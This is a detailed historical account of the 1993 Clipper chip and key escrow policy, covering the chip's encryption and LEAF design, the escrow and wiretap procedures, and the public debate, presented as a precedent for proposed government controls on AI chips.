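# The Clipper chip and key escrow as a precedent for government controls built into AI chips

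## Encryption, wiretaps and export rules before 1993

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip, meant first for telephones, that the US government announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed it. The agency intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers to protect the government's own. The chip would keep conversations secret from rivals, thieves and foreign spies, but government agencies would hold copies of its keys so that police and intelligence services could listen when they had legal authority. This is a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys in case someone needs to decrypt messages later.

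Almost nobody bought the Clipper chip. In 1994 a researcher showed how to use its cipher without giving the government access, and by 2000 officials had abandoned the policy. People now cite Clipper as a precedent when they argue over proposals to build controls into AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The proposals would require these processors to report their location, have a licence to run, or record what they compute.

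### Encrypting a telephone call

Suppose that in 1992 a chief executive calls the company's lawyer to discuss a merger, and each of them has a small box wired between the telephone and the handset. The box converts speech into digits and runs them through a cipher, a mathematical procedure that scrambles and unscrambles data. The cipher needs a key, which is a large number. A different key scrambles the same data differently, and nobody can practically reverse the procedure without the right one. The procedure can therefore be public as long as the key stays secret.

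The two boxes create a new key for each call, called the session key, and discard it when the call ends. They have to agree on this key over the same line as the call, which an eavesdropper may be tapping. Nobody had published a way to do this until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, described a key exchange. Both boxes have a large prime number p and another number g, neither of which is secret. The executive's box picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The lawyer's box does the same with its own secret number b, sending gᵇ mod p. Each box then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, mod p. Both get gᵃᵇ mod p, from which they derive the session key. The eavesdropper has seen both remainders, but working back from either one to a or b takes far too long if p is large enough.

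AT&T's Telephone Security Device, the TSD-3600D, worked this way, and its first version used a 768-bit exchange, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), a memoir by a cryptographer who worked at AT&T in those years. The device also let callers detect an attack that the exchange alone cannot stop, in which an interloper on the line conducts one exchange with the executive and another with the lawyer, then relays the speech between them. Each box displayed a four-character code computed from its session key, and the callers read their codes to each other. With an interloper on the line, the two boxes would hold different keys and the codes would almost certainly not match.

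An eavesdropper who knows the cipher can try every possible key until one turns the gibberish into speech, so the length of the key determines how much work this takes. The TSD-3600D used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government had adopted in the 1970s for unclassified data. A DES key is 56 bits (0s or 1s) long, which gives 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The NSA had wanted an even shorter key when IBM designed the cipher. Every extra bit doubles the work. The Clipper chip's cipher had an 80-bit key, and the 24 extra bits multiply the work by 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. A machine that could try every DES key in a day would need about 46,000 years to try every 80-bit key. In *Clipper Encryption*, a secret briefing sent to the White House, FBI director William Sessions (1993) presented this difference as a selling point. The longer key did give better protection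 against anyone who had to guess it, but key length makes no difference to someone who already has a copy of the key.

### Wiretap orders and export licences

American police needed a court order to listen to the executive's call, either under Title III, the federal wiretap law of 1968, or, in foreign intelligence cases, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. There were narrow exceptions, such as emergencies. A court could also direct telephone companies, landlords and custodians to help. As Sessions explained to the White House, both laws obliged them to give investigators the information and technical assistance needed for the interception.

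A wiretap order let agents listen to a phone line, but if the callers had encrypted their conversation, the agents recorded only noise. No law required callers to use a cipher that the government could read. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country, and companies could make and sell them the equipment.

Selling it abroad was another matter. When the United States drew up its export controls after the Second World War, the customers for encryption were nearly all military, and so encryption went on the munitions list. It was still there in 1993. The State Department licensed it under the same rules as rocket launchers, Blaze recalls, and even putting free encryption software on the internet for download required an arms licence. Software with keys of up to 40 bits could leave the country without an individual review. A 40-bit key is about 65,000 times easier to guess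 than a DES key. (The government began to loosen these rules only in 1996.)

The export rules did not legally apply to sales between Americans, but they affected those sales in practice because a manufacturer that wanted to sell at home and abroad had to build two versions of a product, one strong and one weak. Many built only the weak one, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study based partly on interviews with officials and activists of the period. The export rules therefore worked as domestic controls that Congress had never voted on. Behind the scenes, the NSA had also worked with US allies for years to keep commercial encryption weak enough to break, according to Clint Brooks, the NSA official who developed the key escrow idea. *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow* (Gilmore 2025) quotes this admission from a magazine for former pupils of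 Brooks's school. Gilmore opposed Clipper, but the admission is Brooks's own.

### What worried officials by 1992

The policy of keeping commercial encryption weak depended on knowledge of cryptography staying scarce, but that knowledge was spreading. When Hellman and Diffie did their work in the 1970s, the NSA feared that publishing such research would severely damage intelligence gathering, as Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts. The research continued anyway, and Jarvis and Martin trace its growth from an annual academic conference in California, which began in 1981, to an international association a year later, a journal in 1988, and regular conferences in Asia, Australasia and Europe by 1990.

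In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt messages. It used public-key cryptography, in which people publish one key for others to encrypt with and keep secret a different key that decrypts. Banisar (1995), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, records that in 1991 the FBI asked Senator Joseph Biden to put forward a nonbinding statement that telephone and encryption systems should have back doors for the government. The provision was removed from the bill after a public outcry, but by then, Jarvis and Martin write, it had spurred Zimmermann to finish PGP.

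Zimmermann said the program was for fellow US citizens only, but it spread around the world, and in early 1993 the US Customs Service opened an investigation into its export. Jarvis and Martin think someone may have encouraged Customs to investigate in order to clear the way for key escrow. Their only evidence is that key escrow was announced two months later, so this remains a guess. Prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996 without giving a reason.

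Within the government, the FBI took the hardest line. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the bureau warned that unregulated use of excellent cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". It wanted ciphers that no criminal or spy could break but police could decrypt in real time, and a ban on all other cryptography. According to Banisar, a memo written that year at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes federal computing standards, described the FBI as drafting legislation to control and license all cryptography.

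Encryption was still mostly a future problem for wiretapping, but officials had reason to expect a market for it and were trying to act before that market developed. *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a joint paper by the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department, pointed to several trends: some 19 million people had sent nearly 15 billion e-mails in 1992, cordless telephones were expected to be in 68% of American homes by 2000, and a software publisher could add encryption to a communications package at almost no cost. The paper acknowledged that few people had so far used encryption for voice calls.

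Investigators also had trouble tapping digital telephone lines, and the White House decided to deal with that before encryption. A tap on an old analogue line caught one conversation, but digital equipment mixed thousands together, so investigators needed the telephone company's help to pick out the right one. In December 1991 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, asked President George H. W. Bush to approve a law that would secure the companies' cooperation. EPIC later obtained the top-secret memos under the Freedom of Information Act, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony* (2005) notes. A transcript by Gillogly (1996), in *Bush administration DT/Clipper strategy*, shows that on 15 January 1992 Bush agreed that the Justice Department would seek the telephone law at once and that everyone would "follow through on the encryption problem in about a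 year". Scowcroft described success with the first law as "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix", and expected officials to use the time to work out the options for access more thoroughly.

### The AT&T telephone device

AT&T disrupted this timetable with the TSD-3600D, a device that encrypted calls on any ordinary wired telephone. It announced the device in 1992 and offered it to business executives at $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The same AT&T division built the government's secure telephone, the STU-III, and used some of its security features in the TSD-3600D, which sold for about half the price. For the first time, a drug trafficker could buy encryption as strong and easy to use as a bank's. The device used DES, which was strong enough in 1992 to make a wiretap nearly useless.

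Key escrow, which the NSA conceived to meet the requirements of law enforcement agencies, had been in development since about 1989, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994). Design of the cipher began in 1985, according to a technical fact sheet, *Clipper Chip Technology*. Blaze, however, remembers the NSA drawing up its plans in a hurry after AT&T's announcement. Both accounts can be right, because the idea and the cipher already existed and the rush was to get a working chip ready for one manufacturer's production line. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, describes engineering shortcuts to produce a stripped-down chip quickly.

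Brooks had hoped for a national deliberation on key escrow before anyone put it into practice, but after 1992 the rush left no time for one. In recollections that Gilmore quotes, Brooks later called this hope naive.

Declassified but heavily redacted papers show that in November 1992 the attorney general, William Barr, withdrew from the matter and left the dealings with AT&T to Sessions. Bush had just lost the election to Bill Clinton. On 23 December an FBI official, J. R. Davis, urged Sessions to try one last time to get Scowcroft's approval to ask AT&T to use Clipper in its second phase of production, due to begin in early February. In the memo, the FBI's *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600* (1992), Davis also warned that if news of the "exploitable" chip leaked during the change of president, the incoming administration might disown the plan to avoid a controversy it had not chosen.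 He therefore wanted officials to brief congressional leaders and Clinton's team promptly.

According to BRG's secondhand account, Sessions at some point telephoned AT&T's chief executive, Robert Allen, and personally asked for the change. AT&T reportedly agreed on condition that key escrow became a national standard, in which it would have a head start. The government's side of the bargain, a promise to buy the devices, is better supported because it appears in both Blaze's account and the FBI's own papers. Sessions told the White House in February 1993 that AT&T would have made 10,000 DES units by 1 April, and that 9,000 devices for the government, at about $1,000 each, would cost $9 million. The most likely source of the money was a Justice Department fund of assets seized from criminals. FBI agents and local police needed secure telephones for drug investigations, and the existing ones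 cost about $2,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES model, which soon vanished from the market, and prepared the TSD-3600E, a version with the new chip.

FBI officials made their case to George Tenet, then on the National Security Council staff, on 26 January 1993, within a week of the new administration taking office. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore thought every other option required unsatisfying compromises, while key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

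The agencies that had promoted the chip were less sure it would be enough by itself. Sessions wrote in the joint paper he sent to Tenet on 19 February that technical solutions would work only if they went into all encryption products, and that this required legislation making government-approved encryption compulsory. The reasoning is hard to fault, since a criminal who could choose between telephones with and without government access would presumably choose one without it. But the plan the White House prepared for April included no such law. It relied on federal purchases to create a market, and on the promise that manufacturers who used the chip could sell strong encryption abroad.

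## The 1993 design: how the Clipper chip gave the government access

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip as part of a voluntary program to make telephone calls more private without making wiretaps useless. President Clinton had directed the attorney general to find somebody to hold the keys, buy devices with money from seized criminal assets, and ask makers of encryption hardware to install the chip. The Commerce Department had six months to complete a standard so that other federal agencies could buy the devices too. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) contains these orders, along with answers to questions that officials expected from the public.

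### Promises and open questions

The White House promised that the chip would give police no new power to listen to calls. Police would still need legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and two separate databases would each hold part of what they needed to decrypt a call. Because the chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified, the government would let respected outside experts examine it and publish their findings. The Justice Department would buy several thousand devices from manufacturers. Officials would also review encryption policy more widely, consulting industry, Congress and privacy groups. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the new policy had to accommodate privacy, lawful wiretaps, the building of modern computer networks and the export of American technology. The White House did not say which of these would take priority if they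 conflicted.

The White House expected to license exports of the devices case by case for US companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad, and said it would "review the possibility" of wider sales. The State Department did not agree until February 1994 that escrowed products could go to most foreign customers after an initial review.

The administration also left open whether it would restrict other kinds of encryption by law, calling this a fundamental policy question for the review. It said it was not proposing a ban, but it also did not accept that Americans were "entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product". The FBI had already called for a compulsory system, so people had some reason to read this answer as a warning. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that the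 administration later said it would not propose such a law.

When the government announced the chip, it had not decided who would hold the keys. The choice was still tentative in September, according to *Key Escrow Procedures* (1993), a message on an internet mailing list. On 4 February 1994, nearly ten months after the announcement, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two escrow agents. At the same time, the government approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES), the voluntary federal standard that described the system.

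### How a chip received its keys

The NSA specified what the chip should do, Mykotronx designed the circuits, and VLSI Technology manufactured the blank chips. Mykotronx then programmed them at its facility in Torrance, California. A blank chip cost $16 and a programmed one $26, according to *Clipper Chip Technology*.

The programming equipment gave each chip a serial number and two secret 80-bit keys, a unit key unique to that chip and a family key shared by all Clipper chips. It wrote these, along with some control software, into memory that could be written only once.

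*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of the process and describes the system as it stood in June 1994. Smid managed the key escrow program at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of its outside reviewers.

The chips were programmed in a secure room of the kind the government uses for classified work. Each escrow agent sent officers with random numbers on sealed floppy disks. The officers loaded these into a workstation and typed in some arbitrary characters, and the computer combined these inputs to generate a stream of unit keys. If one agent's officer left the room, everyone had to leave, and unlocking it again required an officer from each agent. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour.

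The workstation also split each unit key into two halves, one for each escrow agent. It did this with an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Here is the procedure with a unit key of 8 bits instead of 80:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 10110010 |
| First half, chosen at random | 01101100 |
| Second half, the exclusive-or of the two rows above | 11011110 |

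Applying exclusive-or to the two halves gives back the unit key. Either half alone reveals nothing about it. If a thief steals the second half, 11011110, the first half could be any of 256 numbers, all equally likely. Each would produce a different unit key, so the thief cannot rule out any of the 256 possible unit keys. The first half alone doesn't help a thief either, because it is a random number.

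Each "half" is as long as the whole 80-bit key, so the word is slightly misleading. Because the halves are combined with exclusive-or, a thief with one of them would still have to guess 80 bits. If the government had instead given each agent 40 bits of the key, the thief would have had to guess only the other 40.

The workstation encrypted both key halves with another key, to which each agent had contributed a part, so neither agent could read even its own half without the other's help. It then wrote the encrypted halves to floppy disks. Officers took the disks back to their agencies in tamper-evident packages and stored them in safes that took two people to open, with duplicates at a second site.

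This separation did not exist when the keys were generated. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) required each half to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". But in practice the agents supplied random seeds, and a single workstation generated the unit key and both halves. Protection at that point depended on the people in the room and on a program they ran afterwards to erase the keys from the computer.

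### Setting up a call

Suppose the chief executive and the lawyer from the earlier example now have AT&T's TSD-3600E, the version with a Clipper chip. One of them presses a button, and the two boxes agree on a session key much as the older models did. Each box then sends this key to its chip.

Before the chip will encrypt anything, it builds the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It starts by encrypting the 80-bit session key with its own unit key, which gives another 80 bits. To these it adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect changes. Finally it encrypts all 128 bits with the family key. If E(key, data) means data encrypted with a key, then

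LEAF = E(F, [E(U, K), N, C])

where F is the family key, U the unit key, K the session key, N the serial number and C the checksum.

The chip sends the LEAF to the chip at the other end, along with an initialization vector, a number that the two chips use to synchronize their encryption. The other chip sends back its own LEAF. Both LEAFs contain the same session key, but each chip encrypts it with its own unit key.

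The LEAF is there for the government. The callers get no benefit from it, because their boxes have already agreed on the session key. They have to send it because a Clipper chip will not decrypt a call until it has received a LEAF that passes its check. If the executive stripped out the LEAF, the lawyer's chip would not decrypt the call. But as Blaze points out, the lawyer's chip does not have the executive's unit key, so it cannot tell whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF is genuine. It has to rely on the checksum, which later proved too short to prevent forgery.

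The April 1993 plan had a longer checksum, of 23 bits, and a 25-bit serial number. The designers later changed these to 16 and 32 bits, which kept the total the same but let the system number about 4.3 billion chips instead of 34 million.

Encryption with the family key hides the serial number, which would show an eavesdropper whose device was on the line. Someone who has the family key can read the serial number but still needs the unit key to recover the session key and hear the conversation.

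### From an intercepted call to its content

Now suppose the FBI suspects the executive of bribery and obtains a court order to tap the telephone. The telephone company sends the intercepted calls to a monitoring site over a leased line, and the agents hear noise. They route the line through a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that holds the family key. The processor removes the outer layer of encryption from each LEAF and displays the serial numbers of the two chips.

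The agents then sent a written certification to both escrow agents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) required it to identify the investigating agency and the person signing, confirm that legal authority existed, give the authority's source and end date, and list the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor. State and local police could also request key components through their chief prosecutor under a second set of rules, and a third set covered foreign intelligence wiretaps.

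In April 1993 the White House published an outline under which investigators would take the court order itself to the people holding the keys. The 1994 rules required investigators only to cite the order, for example by docket number. If the certification was in order, the escrow agents had to release the keys; the rules gave them no role in judging whether the wiretap was justified. The U.S. Department of Justice promised in *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) that a lawyer involved in the investigation would always assure the escrow agents that the wiretap was valid. But when a federal agency signed the certification itself, the lawyer's confirmation could follow "as soon thereafter as practicable", and the rules did not require the escrow agents to wait for it. A false certification might therefore have been discovered only after the keys had been released.

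Two officers from each escrow agent then carry the encrypted halves to the monitoring site on floppy disks. They check that the decrypt processor has the serial number given in the certification, load the disks and type in the wiretap's expiry date. The processor decrypts the halves and combines them by exclusive-or to form the executive's unit key. It uses this key to decrypt the session key in the LEAF, then uses the session key to decrypt the call. Another device turns the digits back into speech.

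One unit key is enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, since both chips use the same session key. The agents can therefore hear the lawyer, and everyone else who talks to the executive on a Clipper telephone, without requesting those people's keys. They can also decrypt the calls they recorded while waiting for the disks. After that they can listen to new calls almost live, because each call starts with a new LEAF containing a session key that the same unit key can decrypt. The planners wanted to eventually send the key halves electronically, so that agents could be decrypting within two hours of a valid request.

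Agents conducting a wiretap are supposed to avoid recording conversations unrelated to the investigation, but they cannot recognise these until the call is decrypted. The Justice Department therefore said that federal criminal wiretap orders should let agents record and keep encrypted calls and discard the irrelevant parts afterwards.

### When the wiretap ended

The rules required an agency's ability to decrypt to end no later than the surveillance did, and the agency could not keep the keys. In the prototype decrypt processor, an officer had to give a command to erase the unit key, and the escrow agents then received a confirmation. If none arrived within a set period, they were to notify the Justice Department, which would investigate. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that later versions would shut off automatically. The first version could therefore reveal that an agency had kept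 a key too long, but it could not stop the agency from using the key in the meantime.

The executive's chip would have the same unit key for life. NIST confirmed that nobody could give a chip new keys after the escrow agents had released the old ones, so an owner who wanted a new key had to buy a new chip. This was because if the government could replace the unit key, users might manage to do it too, and then the escrowed halves would be useless. The senators also asked whether somebody acquiring a chip could find out if its keys had been compromised, and NIST's answer did not describe any way to do so. NIST held that a lawful release did not compromise a chip, because the agency running the wiretap could no longer decrypt calls once the wiretap was over. That is true if every copy of the key is gone, but a surviving copy could be used to decrypt all the chip's later calls and any earlier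 ones that somebody had recorded.

### Why the cipher had to be secret

The outside experts whom the government invited to examine Skipjack concluded that publishing the cipher would not make it easier to break. Their report, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), nevertheless accepted that it had to stay classified. The cipher contained NSA design techniques that the agency did not want foreigners to study, and anybody who knew it could build a device that used it without a working LEAF. The government would then have no access to messages encrypted with its own strong cipher.

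To talk to ordinary Clipper telephones, the device would also have to produce a LEAF that their chips accepted. Its builder would need the family key and the method of constructing the LEAF, so these were secret too. Denning and Smid worried most about such devices. They were less concerned about people who only wanted to talk among themselves, since those people could use a different cipher.

This was a large concession, because criminals could do the same. They could even use both ciphers at once. NIST told the Senate that if a user encrypted a message with DES and then sent it through a Clipper chip, nobody could detect the DES layer from the outside. Investigators would find it only after going through the whole procedure and removing the Clipper encryption.

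Secrecy was also the reason for using hardware. The government was proposing to put secret technology in telephones sold to the public, and people can copy, take apart and change software. The standard therefore required a chip that was highly resistant to reverse engineering, meaning attempts to work out its contents by probing or opening it. Only organisations with security clearances and an agreement with the NSA could see the full specifications.

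All the chips shared a family key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip would have it for all of them. NIST played down this risk, telling the Senate that a thief could use the family key only to read serial numbers, which is correct for that key alone. But someone able to extract it might well get the cipher and the LEAF method from the same chip, and by Denning and Smid's own account, those three together would be enough to build devices that worked with legitimate ones and kept the government out.

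### Safeguards and costs

The planners divided the work so that no one person or office could decrypt a call. Escrow officers watched chips being programmed but could not program them. They loaded keys into decrypt processors but had no processors of their own, and they had no access to the family key. The Justice Department and the FBI each held one part of that key. The computers never displayed keys, so nobody needed to see one in readable form. Every request for a key and every visit to the safes went into a log.

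These precautions mostly guarded against theft and dishonest insiders acting alone. They gave less protection against agencies acting together, because the investigators, the auditors and both escrow agents all belonged to the executive branch. This became a main objection to the system. The Justice Department promised to check that a real wiretap order supported every release to federal agents, but for state and local police it said only that it "may" make such checks. It also said that the procedures gave people under surveillance no rights, and that breaching the procedures would not be grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial. Denning and Smid described the risk of unauthorized access as negligible, but said they had not assessed how well the safeguards worked, and nobody had yet tried the safeguards on a real wiretap.

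NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) records that the first chip was programmed in October 1993 and that the escrow agents held keys for 17,000 chips by March 1994. At that number, the system would have cost more than $900 per chip per year to run, though wider sales would have lowered the figure. Police had no decrypt processor until a single prototype became available around May 1994. As of June, the escrow agents had not released any keys, and they could not until the Justice Department had accredited the system.

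Mykotronx was the only company programming the chips. NIST said that one other firm had shown it had the necessary skills, secure premises and cleared staff, and that it might start production by early 1996.

### Capstone and its plug-in card

Clipper was for telephones. The NSA developed a second chip, Capstone, for computers, with the same cipher and escrow system. Capstone could also establish session keys by itself, generate random numbers, and produce digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anybody has altered it. Secure e-mail needs these functions, but they made the chip much more expensive. *CAPSTONE Chip Technology*, a fact sheet from April 1993, gives an expected price of $85. By June 1994 the estimate was $90 per chip in lots of 10,000, compared with $15 for Clipper.

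Capstone's first use was in a plug-in card for personal computers, meant for the Defense Department's new e-mail system. The NSA called the card Tessera, then renamed it Fortezza after learning that a company owned the first name. The agency was interested in other uses too, and in January 1994 an NSA employee presented the card to the committee writing the 802.11 standard for wireless networks, now known as Wi-Fi (Scaldeferri, 1994, *TESSERA an Overview*).

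The card plugged into a computer, so its owner could write a program that sent the chip one LEAF after another and recorded which ones it accepted. This mattered to researchers because the AT&T telephone gave its owner no way to send test data to the chip inside.

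## The public fight over the standard, 1993 to 1994

On 30 July 1993 NIST published a draft of the Escrowed Encryption Standard and invited comments. It heard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly everyone from industry and the public opposed it. NIST's advisory board on computer security and privacy also held five days of public meetings for the wider review of encryption policy, according to a fact sheet from NIST (1994).

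### What people objected to

When the government approved the standard, NIST published a count of the objections and its replies. These were the main ones (many people raised several):

| Objection | Government bodies | Industry organisations | Individuals | NIST's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced details of the escrow system | 7 | 19 | 213 | The technical details were public, and the rest was a separate matter |
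| The standard might be a first step towards banning other encryption | – | 5 | 200 | It was voluntary, and the administration would not propose a law limiting encryption |
| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 1 | 10 | 199 | It would allow decryption only for lawful wiretaps |
| The cipher was secret | – | 15 | 193 | Escrow would not work if people could use the cipher without it |
| The government should settle its encryption policy first | – | 8 | 181 | The standard allowed agencies to use escrow but did not make them |
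| American companies would become less competitive abroad | – | 8 | 28 | Companies could still make other products |
| The standard would hinder security and not help the police | 1 | 4 | 28 | The cipher was stronger than DES and allowed lawful access |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | – | 1 | 20 | The administration wanted strong encryption to be widely available and affordable |

The 200 people who feared a ban probably did not all reach that fear separately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, had collected 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals by e-mail and forwarded them to NIST, and more than 80% of the 298 repeated points that EFF had made itself. The complaints from industry organisations and government bodies are harder to attribute to a campaign. Nineteen of the 22 industry organisations complained about the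 missing details, as did seven government bodies.

NIST answered that complaint weakly. People wanted to know who would hold the keys and how the police would get them. NIST said these matters were the attorney general's responsibility, and that the law did not require it to consult the public about them. A member of NIST's advisory board called the draft "content-free". The attorney general named the escrow agents only on the day the government announced that it had approved the standard, so nobody could comment on the choice beforehand.

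NIST had a better answer about the secret cipher, because escrow depended on secrecy. But buyers still had to trust the NSA and a few outside reviewers that Skipjack was any good. One person doubted that the chip could keep the cipher secret. NIST estimated in reply that the chip would resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. That is a short time for a chip the government hoped to put in telephones across the country.

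A few comments did change the standard. One person wanted it to require at least two escrow agents, and NIST added the two key halves to it. Another wanted the police to be able to hear both sides of a live conversation, so NIST required both directions of a call to use the same session key. With two different keys, investigators would have needed a court order for each caller or heard only one side.

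### The case for the chip

Supporters of the chip began their argument with the value of wiretaps. Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed Skipjack for the government, defended the chip in public and set out the police's reasons in a February 1994 paper. Blasingame, an opponent, posted the paper to a mailing list in *D.Denning Reply* (1994).

From 1982 to 1991, courts approved 7,467 wiretaps under Title III and similar state laws. By the end of 1991, these had led to 35,851 arrests and 19,259 convictions, or about 2.6 convictions per order. Almost two-thirds of the orders were for drug cases. James Kallstrom, a former head of the FBI's engineering section, estimated that investigators used wiretaps in more than 90% of terrorism cases. In one, Denning wrote, the FBI stopped a Chicago street gang from shooting down an airliner on behalf of the Libyan government. To get an order, investigators had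 to show a court that other methods had failed, were unlikely to work or would be too dangerous, so police could not simply have solved these cases another way.

This is good evidence that wiretaps were useful, although most of it came from the people who conducted them. It does not show that encryption was already defeating wiretaps. Denning acknowledged that there were no "dead bodies" as yet, and the officials she quoted were worried about what would happen once criminals could buy small, cheap devices with good sound. They were asking the public to accept a precaution, which was reasonable because adding government access would have been much harder after millions of people had bought telephones without it.

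Denning also argued that the chip would protect people from illegal wiretaps. A corrupt officer who taps an ordinary telephone line hears everything, but on a Clipper telephone the same officer would hear only noise without the keys. This would have been an improvement for most people in 1994, who had no encryption on their telephones. A DES telephone would also have given some protection, without the government keeping its keys.

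In a *Wired* article quoted on an MIT course page called *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, Stewart Baker of the NSA complained that some opponents of key escrow would not trust the escrow agents, the courts "or anybody else for that matter", and that they wanted to make wiretapping impossible instead of relying on the law to control it.

### Whether criminals would use it

Denning's paper answered the objection that criminals would avoid the chip, which NIST didn't really do. An encrypting telephone works only if the person at the other end has a compatible one. Law enforcement officials assumed that most manufacturers would not build encrypting telephones without a large legal market. If Clipper became the norm, criminals would have trouble finding any other kind to buy, and few of the people they called would have a compatible one.

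This argument is stronger for telephones than for computers. Somebody has to manufacture a telephone, but anyone could copy PGP for free. Elmer-DeWitt (1994) reported in *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, for Time magazine, that Phil Zimmermann was already working on a version for voice calls. A gang could also buy matching devices for its own members, even if nobody else had one. And the argument assumes that Clipper would sell well.

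By October 1995 Denning had partly conceded to critics. In a reply to letters in Technology Review, which LaMacchia (1995) posted to a mailing list, Denning wrote that critics made "an important point" about criminals, and that without laws controlling the sale of encryption, other products would flood the American market.

### The case against the chip

The administration assumed that officials would follow the rules, while its opponents wanted to know what would happen if officials broke them or somebody changed them.

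Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, examined this second possibility. The president could dismiss the heads of both escrow agencies. The attorney general had issued the key-release rules without public consultation and could change them the same way. A future president could therefore secretly and lawfully order the agents to give keys to an intelligence agency. A chip kept its unit key for life, so people who bought a Clipper telephone because they trusted the Clinton administration would also have to trust every later administration for as long as they used it.

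Froomkin also expected wiretapping to become much cheaper. East Germany's secret police had needed 6,000 people to listen to telephone calls, but computers that could recognise voices and search for particular words would soon be able to do much of that work. The cost of listening had limited surveillance, and he thought law and politics might be the only limits in future.

Froomkin did not think any of this made the voluntary scheme unconstitutional. The government could buy whatever telephones it liked, hold keys and encourage other people to join in. But he argued that if a law made escrow compulsory, forcing somebody to hand over a key would count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts normally require a warrant for a search, but they had made exceptions for some routine checks, such as drug tests for customs employees. They might extend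 these exceptions to businesses that used encryption, but probably not to private individuals.

The outcome under the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, was less certain. People might speak less freely, or avoid joining unpopular groups, if the government could decrypt their messages, and judges would have to weigh this against the need to fight crime and protect national security. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would be little help against escrow itself, because an unused key does not incriminate anyone. Congress never passed such a law, so these remained predictions.

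Companies had commercial reasons to object. Above all, they feared that foreign customers would refuse equipment to which the US government held the keys. Four industry organisations had also told NIST that software would be cheaper and more useful than a special chip. NIST replied that it was hard to make escrow secure in software, and invited companies to help find a way. Two dozen companies and trade groups opposed Clipper, but an Apple lobbyist, Jim Burger, exaggerated when he told Time that industry was "unanimous" against it, since AT&T had agreed to put the chip in its telephone.

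### What "voluntary" meant

Officials repeatedly answered critics by saying that nobody had to use the chip. This was true, even for federal agencies. Before the government approved the standard, an agency that wanted escrowed encryption would have needed a formal waiver from the requirement to use DES. After approval, it could simply specify escrow when it bought equipment.

The government still meant to make the chip the norm, and it had two ways to do so. It could buy enough devices to lower the price, which would also give people who wanted to talk securely to government offices a reason to buy compatible ones. And it could let companies export escrowed products to most customers while still restricting other strong encryption. The White House (1994) promised that escrowed products would be more secure, more convenient and less expensive than others readily available. Elmer-DeWitt called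 this "a marketing approach". It had already worked on AT&T, which announced its switch from DES to Clipper the same day the White House announced the chip.

Froomkin objected that this approach left Congress out. The Justice Department could buy telephones with money from seized assets without asking Congress for funds, although NIST pointed out that Congress could still review the fund. The standard would also be very hard to challenge in court, because a person who sues normally has to show an injury, and officials could say that an optional standard injured nobody. Froomkin thought NIST had used the same reasoning to dismiss objections that deserved an answer. His criticism seems fair for the objection about criminals, though NIST did address the one about secrecy.

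EFF worried that the government might make the chip compulsory in practice without banning anything. In a debate with Denning in March 1994, its co-founder John Perry Barlow gave the example of people having to use a Clipper chip to file their tax returns. Barlow said EFF would much prefer that the government drop the chip, but was asking only that nobody be required to use it. When the moderator asked Denning whether the chip was a first step towards outlawing other encryption, she said no.

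### The FBI documents and the denials

On 3 May 1994 officials told Congress the same thing. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, testified that the administration was not seeking any law to restrict encryption within the United States, according to a NIST press release (1994). Jo Ann Harris, an assistant attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that the government had "absolutely no intention" of making private citizens use a particular kind of encryption or of making other kinds a crime.

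In August 1995, EPIC (1995) compared Harris's testimony with FBI papers it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They included the joint paper of February 1993, which Harris's own department had helped write and which called for compulsory government-approved encryption. David Sobel, EPIC's lawyer, said the papers showed that the program's architects had always known escrow would eventually have to be mandatory.

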